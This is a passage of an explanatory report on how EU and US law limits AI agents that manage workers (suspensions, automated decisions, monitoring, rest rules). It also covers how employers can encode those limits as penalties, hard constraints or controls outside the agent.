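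If she disputes the suspension, she can request a review, as can her representatives where national law allows. The platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. The article's heading is "Human review", but its text requires only that the platform review the decision. A language model could write a precise reply in seconds, so some platforms will be tempted to use one. A court would probably require a human reviewer because of the heading and the contact person's role. But the article does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who suspended her, which is a weakness.

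If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it. If the platform suspends her on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to reply, but it should have corrected an unlawful suspension by 15 March. A platform that waits for complaints before checking its decisions will therefore often be late. If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation.

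The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. They need that protection because overturning many decisions costs the platform money.

Workers' representatives must take part in the two-yearly evaluation and receive its results. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. Luna's underlying model apparently changed within months, so a two-yearly evaluation could examine the decisions of a system that the company has already replaced.

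Article 11 does not cover self-employed workers who are "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, meaning those who sell to consumers through an online intermediary. That regulation has its own rules on suspensions and complaints. The European Commission has proposed repealing it, but a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would keep those rules. Article 10 does not exclude business users, so a person must make any decision to suspend them.

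### Article 22 of the GDPR

A technician at the lift firm can use Articles 10 and 11 only if the firm counts as a platform. Otherwise her main protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, and the EU's AI Act will add an oversight duty. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let her reach a human, state her view and contest the decision.

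The word "solely" gives employers a reason to have a person click "approve". Dutch judges had to decide whether that is enough in cases that drivers brought against Uber and its rival Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud and told them the decision was final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and the first court accepted this. In April 2023, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge, and they had not heard the drivers' side.

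In the linked cases, drivers wanted to know how the companies managed them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. The appeal court treated several such processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and rating drivers. Article 22 can therefore cover an agent's everyday management of workers as well as dismissals.

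The court also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding the explanation, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

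Later that year the Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some recommendations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In SCHUFA (2023), the court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have had no remedy, since the agency would say it had made no decision and the lender could not explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person has not objected.

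Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, an agent's list of people to dismiss could itself be the decision if the manager almost always follows it. But SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, and a single employer cannot claim not to know about its own system. A national court might therefore look directly at the manager's actions, as the Amsterdam judges did.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone does not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against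 the person's.

An agent built on a language model can always produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe what caused the decision. To test the cause, the employer could rerun the shift allocation 100 times with a technician's refusals removed from her record, and tell her how often she would have got the shift.

### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has not yet changed Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal turned the article from a right "not to be subject" to automated decisions into a list of the conditions under which a company may take them. It also stated that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this abandoned a prohibition with limited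 exceptions.

The member states' governments backed away from the change. Their May 2026 draft returned to the "right not to be subject", according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026). The sentence about contracts remained only in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, regretted this and called the sentence the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and Parliament should settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the governments and Parliament agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies.

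If a human dispatcher assigned the lift firm's repairs until last year, a technician can argue that automated assignment is not necessary for her contract. Under the draft recital, a human's ability to do the job would no longer prevent the firm from automating it, but the firm would have to choose the least intrusive of equally effective systems.

### Luna's dismissal recommendation

Luna recommended dismissing an employee at Andon Market, and people at Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried out the recommendation. European law did not apply to that dismissal, but it would apply to the same events at the company's café in Stockholm.

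Andon Labs' handling of its AI agent's firing recommendation would probably pass Article 22, because staff started the inquiry, knew the case, and considered the legal and ethical implications before acting, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Uber could not show that much about its reviewers.

It is less clear that a person decided on the dismissal, as Article 10 would require on a platform. According to The Next Web, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said the company would intervene if Luna decided on something unlawful or unethical, and he did not put this dismissal in that category. That describes a veto, whereas a person making the decision has to consider whether dismissal is the right response and whether something milder would do. A formal warning was an obvious alternative, since Luna had first suggested one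 and its own handbook put a warning before dismissal.

If staff prompt an agent to move from a warning to a dismissal and then cite its recommendation, the recommendation adds little to what they already thought. The employee also cannot tell whom to persuade, because the company can attribute the decision to Luna, while Luna's log traces it back to the company. Written reasons signed by a named person would settle this. Mintz (2026), a US law firm, gives employers similar advice and expects courts and juries to treat the managers "who press the button" as the decision makers, whatever the software recommended.

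### Fewer shifts every week

An agent can also push a worker out without dismissing her. Suppose the lift firm becomes a platform that pays technicians by the hour and guarantees no hours. The agent offers one technician 40 hours of work in the first week and two hours fewer each week after that. After ten weeks her income has halved, and after 20 she has none, though she still has a contract.

Article 10 requires a human decision for restrictions and for "any other decision of equivalent detriment". Losing two hours would hardly count and losing all 40 surely would, but no particular week marks the point where the loss becomes serious enough. A court should compare the worker's current hours with her earlier hours, because otherwise a platform could avoid Article 10 by cutting them gradually. To be safe, the platform could require a person to decide before the agent cuts any worker's offers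 to more than 10% below that worker's average for the previous three months. In this example, a person would have to review the cut in the fourth week, when the offer falls to 34 hours.

Her right to an explanation starts earlier, since Article 11 covers any decision about access to work, so she could ask in the second week. But she sees only her own job offers and may assume, perhaps correctly, that fewer lifts are breaking down. The evaluation could show that technicians who decline night jobs lose hours, but probably too late to help her.

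The directive gives her one strong advantage if the cuts began after she asked for a review. Platforms may not end a worker's contract, or do anything equivalent, because she used her rights. In most proceedings, once she establishes facts that suggest this happened, the platform must prove it had another reason.

If the firm is not a platform, a worker can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, since the Amsterdam court treated assigning rides as an automated decision. The firm would argue that automated assignment is necessary for the contract. If that argument succeeds, she can still ask for human review and contest the decision, but nobody has to look at her case until she complains.

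### Do reviewers change anything?

Some human reviewers almost never change software's decisions, and others spend very little time on them. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could move a person to another group but did so in 0.58% of cases. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

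Reviewers who rarely change the software's decisions may be careless, or the software may usually be right. Experiments can help tell these explanations apart by making the software wrong on purpose. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Without AI advice, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so managers might do better.

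Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the readings were correct, whatever the reader's experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

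People may defer to advice whether it comes from a human or an algorithm. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including civil servants, on decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. This is evidence against the idea that people trust machines blindly, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer will judge a worker's case independently.

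Reviewers do better when they know something the software does not. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they could not see that it was wrong and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had other information about the families. The drivers' accounts would have given reviewers at Uber the same kind of information, so a hearing before the decision is more useful than a conversation afterwards.

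In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that participants accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by committing to an answer before they saw the AI's. Explanations alone worked less well. Participants liked the more effective designs least, so a firm that asks its managers which system they prefer may choose a less effective one.

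Employers can reasonably object that reviewers also overrule good recommendations. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. But a prediction of how long people will stay can be right on average and still wrong about a particular person, and a dismissal needs a sound reason in the individual case.

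The number of overturned decisions is therefore a poor measure of how well people review them. An employer could learn more by occasionally giving reviewers invented cases with wrong recommendations, such as one that counts sick days as unexcused absences, and recording how many of the errors they catch. The employer should also record how long reviewers spend on real cases.

Time is the main constraint on human review. If the lift firm's 12 technicians each do three repairs a day, the agent makes 180 assignments a week. Checking each for two minutes would take six hours, and the reviewer would soon stop reading them. The firm would do better to leave routine assignments to the agent and give a manager an hour for each case in which someone may lose income or a job. The manager should see the technician's record and hear her account before opening the agent's recommendation.

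## AI managers of ordinary employees

If the lift firm were a platform, EU law would specify how it must decide whether to dismiss a technician. Employers that are not platforms have much more freedom. The rules on rest periods, the proportionality rulings and the GDPR protect warehouse pickers, office clerks and shop assistants, but the Platform Work Directive's bans do not apply to their employers.

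Many of those employers already manage people with software. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies reported using AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among the uses. Staff often know little about it. According to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), only 18% of people in work had received a detailed explanation of their employer's digital technologies, and another 16% had heard about them without any details.

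### The ban on reading emotions

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, binds employers directly. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. A lift firm would break the ban if its AI agent phoned a technician at 02:00 and concluded from her tone that she resented the call. The ban would not apply if she typed "I'm sick of these nights" and the agent noted that she was resentful, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude written text. If she worked for a digital labour platform, both inferences would be illegal. The Act's preamble treats tiredness as a physical state,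 not an emotion, so the agent may check whether she is alert enough to work in a lift shaft.

Monitoring in British call centres is an example of what the ban prevents. In Pannini and Benassi's (2026) survey of telecoms and finance call centres, *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, 81.3% of respondents said their employer recorded their voices constantly, typically with software that scores sentiment. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and staff could challenge a score.

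Britain is outside the EU, so the ban does not protect these workers. An employer in Ireland could not lawfully score its staff's tone of voice, but it could probably score the customers' anger, which the Commission's guidelines allow, and cut the bonus of whoever took the call. The worker would lose the same money, perhaps because the customer was already angry before the call.

### High-risk systems

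The AI Act permits most other AI systems for managing workers but classifies them as high-risk. This category includes systems used to hire workers, make decisions on promotion, dismissal or the terms of employment, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. An agent that only sends the nearest available technician to each job would probably fall outside it, because a van's position is neither behaviour nor a trait. If the agent also favours technicians who reply quickly, or measures their idle time, it is high-risk. Systems with a minor preparatory role can be exempt, but not if they profile individuals.

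Aloisi and De Stefano point out that some management software falls outside the Act's definition of AI. A shop that uses a fixed rule written by a person to dismiss anyone who is late five times may therefore have fewer duties under the Act than a shop that uses a language model to suggest a warning. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the fixed rule.

Before an employer starts using a high-risk system, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to supervise the system, though they need not make each decision themselves. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers when the system makes or supports decisions about them. Pape notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the AI Act imposes fewer obligations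 on companies that use these systems than on those that supply them. The AI Act gives workers no equivalent of the platform worker's right to a reply within two weeks.

An employer can also take on the supplier's duties without intending to. If the lift firm buys a general-purpose assistant and instructs it to run the rota and rate the technicians, the firm turns it into a high-risk system and becomes its provider under the Act. The firm would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the assistant's original supplier to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A firm with 12 technicians would do better to buy a product designed for managing staff.

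None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For employment systems, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. It also weakened a duty that already applied. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

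Systems in use before December 2027 stay exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could install an AI manager in November 2027 and avoid the new duties as long as it made no significant design changes. But if switching the underlying model, as happened with Luna, counts as significant, few AI managers would keep the exemption for long.

### Targets that privacy law does not reach

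An agent can wear a technician out without breaking any of the rules on data. Suppose it raises her target from three repairs a day to four. Each repair takes two hours plus a half-hour drive, so she needs ten hours a day to meet the target. If she works those hours, her record will show 50 hours a week, and the firm will eventually exceed the 48-hour average. If she instead cuts each repair to an hour and a half, she finishes in eight hours and her record shows nothing unusual. The firm can enforce the target using only the number of repairs she completes each week, which is about the least intrusive record it could keep.

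Aloisi and De Stefano argue against relying on privacy law because a system can comply with data protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and excessive pressure. They add that employers may raise targets because AI supposedly makes staff more efficient, even when staff spend much of their time correcting its errors. They are largely right, since employers need hardly any data to set a harsh target. However, data protection law can limit pressure that comes from constant measurement, as the Federal Labour Court's ruling on insurance claims handlers showed.

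Employers' organisations reply that existing law is enough. BusinessEurope, which represents them at EU level, rejected new binding standards on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting* (2025). The best argument for that position is that new rules might only repeat existing labour law and add paperwork. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety already covers risks from the pace of work, and a 2002 directive requires larger employers to consult staff representatives about substantial changes in how they organise work.

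This argument is good on what the law covers but weaker on enforcement. The 1989 directive sets no maximum pace, so an inspector would have to show that four repairs a day endangers this firm's technicians. The 2002 directive applies, depending on the country, to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, so it does not cover the lift firm.

### A works council's consent

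Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before it introduces a technical device to monitor their conduct or performance. German courts apply this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers an AI agent that receives van positions and reply times. The council also has a say in daily start and finish times and in temporary overtime, and therefore in much of the rota.

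If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a board decision can face a court order to stop.

Under Article 8 or the GDPR, a judge or regulator has to find that monitoring goes too far, but a works council can refuse a system simply because staff dislike it. The council can also bargain, for example by accepting van tracking during shifts in return for a rule against messages after 20:00. It also has some influence over targets, because it can make its agreement to the software depend on how the firm will use the figures.

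A conciliation board can overrule the council, but courts can overturn the board's decision. In the dispute over the claims handlers, the Federal Labour Court overturned a board's approval of the insurer's software. The council has no say over monitoring if the employer cannot see the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to block a company's rules on using ChatGPT because staff used private accounts that the employer could not read.

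Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, though large companies usually do. A workplace needs only five permanent employees to elect one, so the 12 lift technicians could elect a council with one member. When a council has to assess an AI system, it can call in an expert at the employer's expense, and a single member would certainly need that help.

Employers worry that such negotiations delay useful technology. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. Three firms are too few to settle the question, but the result gives employers a reason to try consultation before opposing it.

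### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission has promised a Quality Jobs Act that would set rules for ordinary employers too. It consulted unions and employers a second time from 20 July to 28 September 2026. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas for action. The aims are to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. In the first consultation, the Commission also mentioned human control and a principle of proportionality, but it required any new rule to show "clear added value" over existing law.

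The right to disconnect is not among the five areas, but the results of the separate consultation on it should feed into the Act, according to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026). She notes that the Commission has not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several. In *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*, ETUC pointed out that the Commission's programme for the year contained no directive on disconnection and demanded one.

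The European Parliament asked for much more in its December 2025 resolution. It wants the following rules to apply to every employer in the EU:

- **Data:** no processing of data about workers' emotions or private communications, and no data collection while they are off duty.
- **Decisions:** a person must always decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and disciplinary action.
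- **Consultation:** employers must consult staff representatives on new systems, and on updates that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time.
- **Enforcement:** labour inspectors must check the systems' effects on health and have access to information about them.

If this became law, the lift firm's agent could no longer send a technician a formal warning over her van standing still for 25 minutes. The ban on processing private messages has exceptions for legal obligations and for protecting someone's vital interests. The firm might therefore still let the agent scan messages for dangerous faults, but not for signs that a technician wants to leave. Parliament also asked the Commission to keep the burden proportionate for small companies. Its resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose the law.

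ETUC wants a directive based on the principle that humans stay in control. Aloisi and De Stefano would go further and require collective bargaining over the introduction and design of such systems, because a briefing shortly before installation gives workers no real influence. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Finnish unions' joint office in Brussels, fears that the political climate will weaken the reform, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). She also asks who is responsible for a serious accident if an employer gave its staff no time to check the AI's output.

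Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December 2026, but the Commission had not published it by 5 December. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's draft to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would apply to the lift firm at the end of 2031.

### American state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the limits on AI managers come mainly from the states. California came close to a general law in 2025, when its legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied primarily on software, a person would have had to review other evidence. Employers would also have had to tell workers about the software.

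Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October. He objected that its notice requirements covered even the most harmless tools, and pointed to new regulations from the state's privacy agency. SB 7's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. Laws passed in the 2026 session normally take effect no earlier than January 2027, so no such ban binds California employers today.

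From 1 January 2027, the privacy agency's regulations will apply when a business lets software replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring, pay, the assignment of work, suspension or dismissal. The business must notify workers beforehand, explain its use of the software on request, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a person. But the regulations cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or deal in personal data on a large scale. A firm with 12 technicians would almost certainly be exempt.

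California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, provides protections that Aloisi and De Stefano find missing in privacy law. Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers can ask for data on their own work speed from the past 90 days. The law applies to employers with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 in warehouses across the state. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

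In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses under a law that requires employers to disclose quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it evaluated workers against their peers. An AI manager could go further and set a different pace for each worker every hour without ever stating a number. If the law did not cover such a system, employers could avoid disclosing quotas by making them less predictable, which would be worse for workers.

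Other states require notice of monitoring or of AI use. Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor email, phone calls or internet use have had to tell new staff in writing and get their acknowledgement. The penalty rises from $500 for a first offence to $3,000 for a third or later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar, older laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. New York's law does not limit how much an employer can monitor once it has given notice, whereas the European Court of Human Rights treats notice as only one factor in assessing monitoring.

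California bans tracking a vehicle without its owner's consent, but the lift firm owns the vans. A technician whose van reports its position all night would have to rely on the state constitution's right to privacy, which also binds private employers and which courts apply case by case. The limits on the lift firm's agent compare as follows:

| Practice | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
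| Long hours and short nights | 48 hours a week on average, 11 hours' daily rest | No weekly maximum; overtime pay after 8 hours a day or 40 a week |
| Evening messages | Depends on the country | No ban; the firm must pay for work done in reply |
| Tracking vans after work | Unlawful under the GDPR without a real need | The van's owner may consent; constitutional claim possible |
| Inferring emotions from voice or face | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific ban |
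| Using an agent without notice or oversight | GDPR requires notice now; AI Act duties start on 2 December 2027 | No general duty on a firm this small |
| Dismissal by software alone | Article 22 of the GDPR restricts it | No general ban in force |
| Unreasonable repair targets | General duty to protect health | Quota law covers only large warehouses |
| Monitoring without staff consent | Needs a works council's agreement in Germany, if staff have elected one | Allowed, unless a union contract forbids it |

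## Writing the limits into an agent's goals

An employer that knows which limits apply still has to make its agent keep them. It can use a penalty, which lowers the agent's score whenever the agent breaks a rule, or a hard constraint, which is a condition the agent's plan must satisfy. An agent that maximises its score will break a rule whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. A hard constraint prevents this by excluding any plan that breaks the rule, however large the gain.

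### A call worth €180

Suppose a customer reports a fault in an empty lift at 21:00 and promises the lift firm a €300 bonus if the lift runs again by midnight. The standby technician is busy. Another technician lives nearby, but she finished her shift at 16:30 and is in the middle of her 11 hours of daily rest. There is a 0.6 chance that she would answer, come out and finish in time, so calling her is worth €180 on average (0.6 × €300), while not calling her is worth nothing.

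| Bonus | Average gain from calling | Rule | Score for calling | Does the agent call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | 180 | Penalty of 100 | +80 | Yes |
| €300 | 180 | Penalty of 200 | −20 | No |
| €500 | 300 | Penalty of 200 | +100 | Yes |
| Any | Any | Hard constraint | None | No |

A penalty of €5,000 would stop all these calls, because no customer pays a bonus that large. But the penalty can still fail when a job might not break the rule. Suppose an early-evening repair earns €180, and there is a 2% chance that it runs past 21:00 and cuts into the 11 hours before the technician's next shift at 08:00. Assigning it scores 0.98 × 180 − 0.02 × 5,000, or about 76, so the agent takes the risk.

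*SARC*, a proposal for building legal duties into AI agents, shows that any finite penalty leaves some risky actions profitable (Besanson, 2026). If the gain is G and the penalty is M, the risky action pays on average whenever the chance of a breach is below G ÷ (G + M), which is about 3.5% here. A penalty of €50,000 lowers the threshold to under 0.4%, but the agent then turns down useful work, because even a 1% risk costs it €500 on average.

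A hard constraint that forbade any chance of too little overnight rest would stop the agent from ever assigning evening work, because every repair can overrun. The firm should instead apply the rule to something the agent controls, the start of the next shift. If a repair ends at 22:00, the agent must move the next start from 08:00 to 09:00.

### The same choice in symbols

Researchers often model such an agent as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (the time, the open jobs, who is resting), takes an action and receives a reward. Its next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. With a penalty, the agent looks for the way of choosing actions that does this:

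maximise E[ Σ (rₜ − M × cₜ) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is 1 if the agent breaks the rule at that step and 0 if it does not, and M is the penalty. Σ adds up all the steps, and E takes the average over everything that chance may bring. A constrained Markov decision process takes the breaches out of the score and gives them a line of their own:

maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ β

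β is the average number of breaches the rule allows. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on how agents can explore safely while they learn, uses a standard form in which β is above zero and later steps count for slightly less. This form suits a budget, such as money for overtime, but not daily rest. If β were two a month, the agent could interrupt technicians' rest twice a month and would pick the two nights that earned it the most reward. Both interruptions could fall on the same technician.

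If β is zero, any plan with a chance of a breach is forbidden, because cₜ is never negative. In practice it is simpler to check each action. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a constraint that applies at every step amounts to removing the forbidden actions from the agent's options. At 21:00 the lift agent could still hire an outside contractor or wait until morning, but it could not call the resting technician.

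### What a penalty does to a firm requirement

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives three reasons not to use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements when training neural networks. One is that sometimes no penalty gives the right result. Suppose a staff agreement lets the agent send each off-duty technician two job offers a week, and each offer is worth €5 to the firm. If the penalty per offer is below €5, the agent sends as many as it can, and if it is above €5, the agent sends none, so no penalty makes it stop at two.

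Another reason is that finding a tolerable penalty takes trial and error. In one of their examples, the search took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method needed one.

The third reason is accountability, which matters most for workers. Everybody can see what the firm has done if it lowers the minimum rest from 11 hours to nine, but lowering a penalty from 200 to 150 looks like routine tuning, and a works council could not tell from either number how much rest the technicians will get.

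A larger penalty does not always help. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes a simulated tutoring program that earned points for keeping pupils engaged and lost points when their learning suffered. In the larger experiments, varying the size of the penalty a hundredfold did not change the outcome.

Penalties are still the right tool for preferences. The lift firm would like short drives and an even spread of dull jobs, but it should accept a long drive when a customer needs help.

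### Where the rule has to sit

At Andon Market, Luna had an instruction to make a profit and no formula to maximise. An employer can add "respect rest times" to such an instruction, but nobody knows how much weight the language model will give those words against profit, so they are neither a penalty nor a constraint.

Besanson calls a legal duty that exists only in an agent's instructions "an aspiration", and ranks the alternatives by how hard they are to bypass. Code in the program that plans the agent's steps is harder to bypass than instructions, and a tool that refuses forbidden requests is harder still. The strongest option is a control outside the agent, such as a phone system that does not connect the agent's calls to technicians who are resting.

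Every route the agent can use to contact workers has to pass the same check. If the lift agent has email, a phone line and a dispatch app, blocking only the app leaves the other two open. The check also depends on accurate data, since the agent can call a resting technician if the system wrongly lists her as on duty. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, his method allowed no breaches of hard constraints while the checks were accurate, but breaches increased as he made the checks less reliable.

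The agent should not write the checks itself. *OptiTree* (2025), a paper on language models that write planning programs, lists forgetting the minimum rest as a typical mistake in staff rotas.

### Sorting the legal limits

How a firm can specify a limit depends on what kind of limit it is:

| Kind of limit | Examples | How to specify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 11 consecutive hours of rest; 48 hours a week on average | A calculation that blocks the rota or the message |
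| Ban on inputs | Location off duty; emotional state; private conversations | The data never reaches the agent |
| Decision reserved for a person | Dismissal; suspension; equally harmful cuts in work | The agent has no tool that can carry it out |
| Open standard | "Very significantly"; "proportionate"; "undue pressure" | A cautious rule, a model's judgement or referral to a person |

Fixed numbers are the easiest to encode. *Enhancing Genetic Algorithms with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) writes work legislation into a staff rota as conditions such as this one, which forbids a morning shift straight after a night shift:

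x(night, day d) + x(morning, day d + 1) ≤ 1

Each x is 1 if the employee works that shift and 0 if she does not, so a rota that contains both shifts adds up to 2 and is invalid. An employer in the EU would need another line to rule out an afternoon shift followed by a morning shift, because the two are only eight hours apart in a system of three eight-hour shifts.

Call-outs require finer measurement of rest. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023) encodes the EU's driving and rest rules for lorry drivers as states, such as driving and daily rest, with stopwatches attached. In the simplest case, a driver can leave the regular daily rest state only when its stopwatch shows 11 hours. For a lift technician, the stopwatch would start when her last job ended and reset if she had to work again.

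Even a numerical rule needs interpretation. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, study a two-sentence rule that allows nine hours of driving a day, or up to ten hours twice a week. If a ten-hour drive begins on Sunday and ends on Monday, the text does not specify which week it counts toward. The programmer has to choose, perhaps without noticing that the choice is a legal one. According to Müller and Joosten, one program that reads drivers' records can be set to choose the allocation that produces the lowest fine. Guintchev and colleagues add that a mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the law.

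The lift firm has to make a similar choice about whether a two-minute reply restarts the 11 hours, because the question is unsettled. Someone should make that choice, write down the reason and sign it. A smaller problem arises when the clocks go forward in March. A technician who stops work at 21:00 that night and starts at 08:00 has had only ten hours' rest, so the program must count elapsed time.

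The numerical limits also vary by country. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, lists several places that could determine which law applies, including where the system operates, where its developer is based and where the people it affects are. For working time, the worker's location is the only sensible choice, because otherwise a firm could escape the 11-hour rule by moving its server.

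Bans on inputs work best when another program withholds the data from the agent. To avoid contacting people who are resting, the agent needs only a list of who is available, which a separate program can produce from the record of hours. The ban is weaker if the agent can get the same facts another way, such as by reconstructing idle time from billing records. The firm also loses the use of some helpful information, such as the fact that an off-duty technician is standing next to the broken lift.

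For decisions reserved for a person, the agent may propose an action but has no means of carrying it out. Besanson requires a time limit on every referral, after which the proposed action lapses. This protects a technician if nobody reads a proposal to suspend her. But a lapse would hurt her if she had requested something herself, such as a night off because her child is ill, so the firm should treat silence on such requests as approval.

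### Three ways to handle an open standard

No formula can establish whether standby affects a worker's free time "very significantly" or whether a tracker is proportionate. The firm can set a cautious rule, use a language model to judge, or ask a person.

A cautious rule might treat every standby night with a response time under 30 minutes as working time. Technicians can check such a rule, and it takes almost no effort to apply, but it rules out some lawful arrangements. If a hospital wanted a technician within 20 minutes, the firm would need 14 technicians instead of 12, even though a court might have counted those nights as rest. A fixed rule can also be too lax, since a night of constant calls is not rest even if the technician has 45 minutes to respond.

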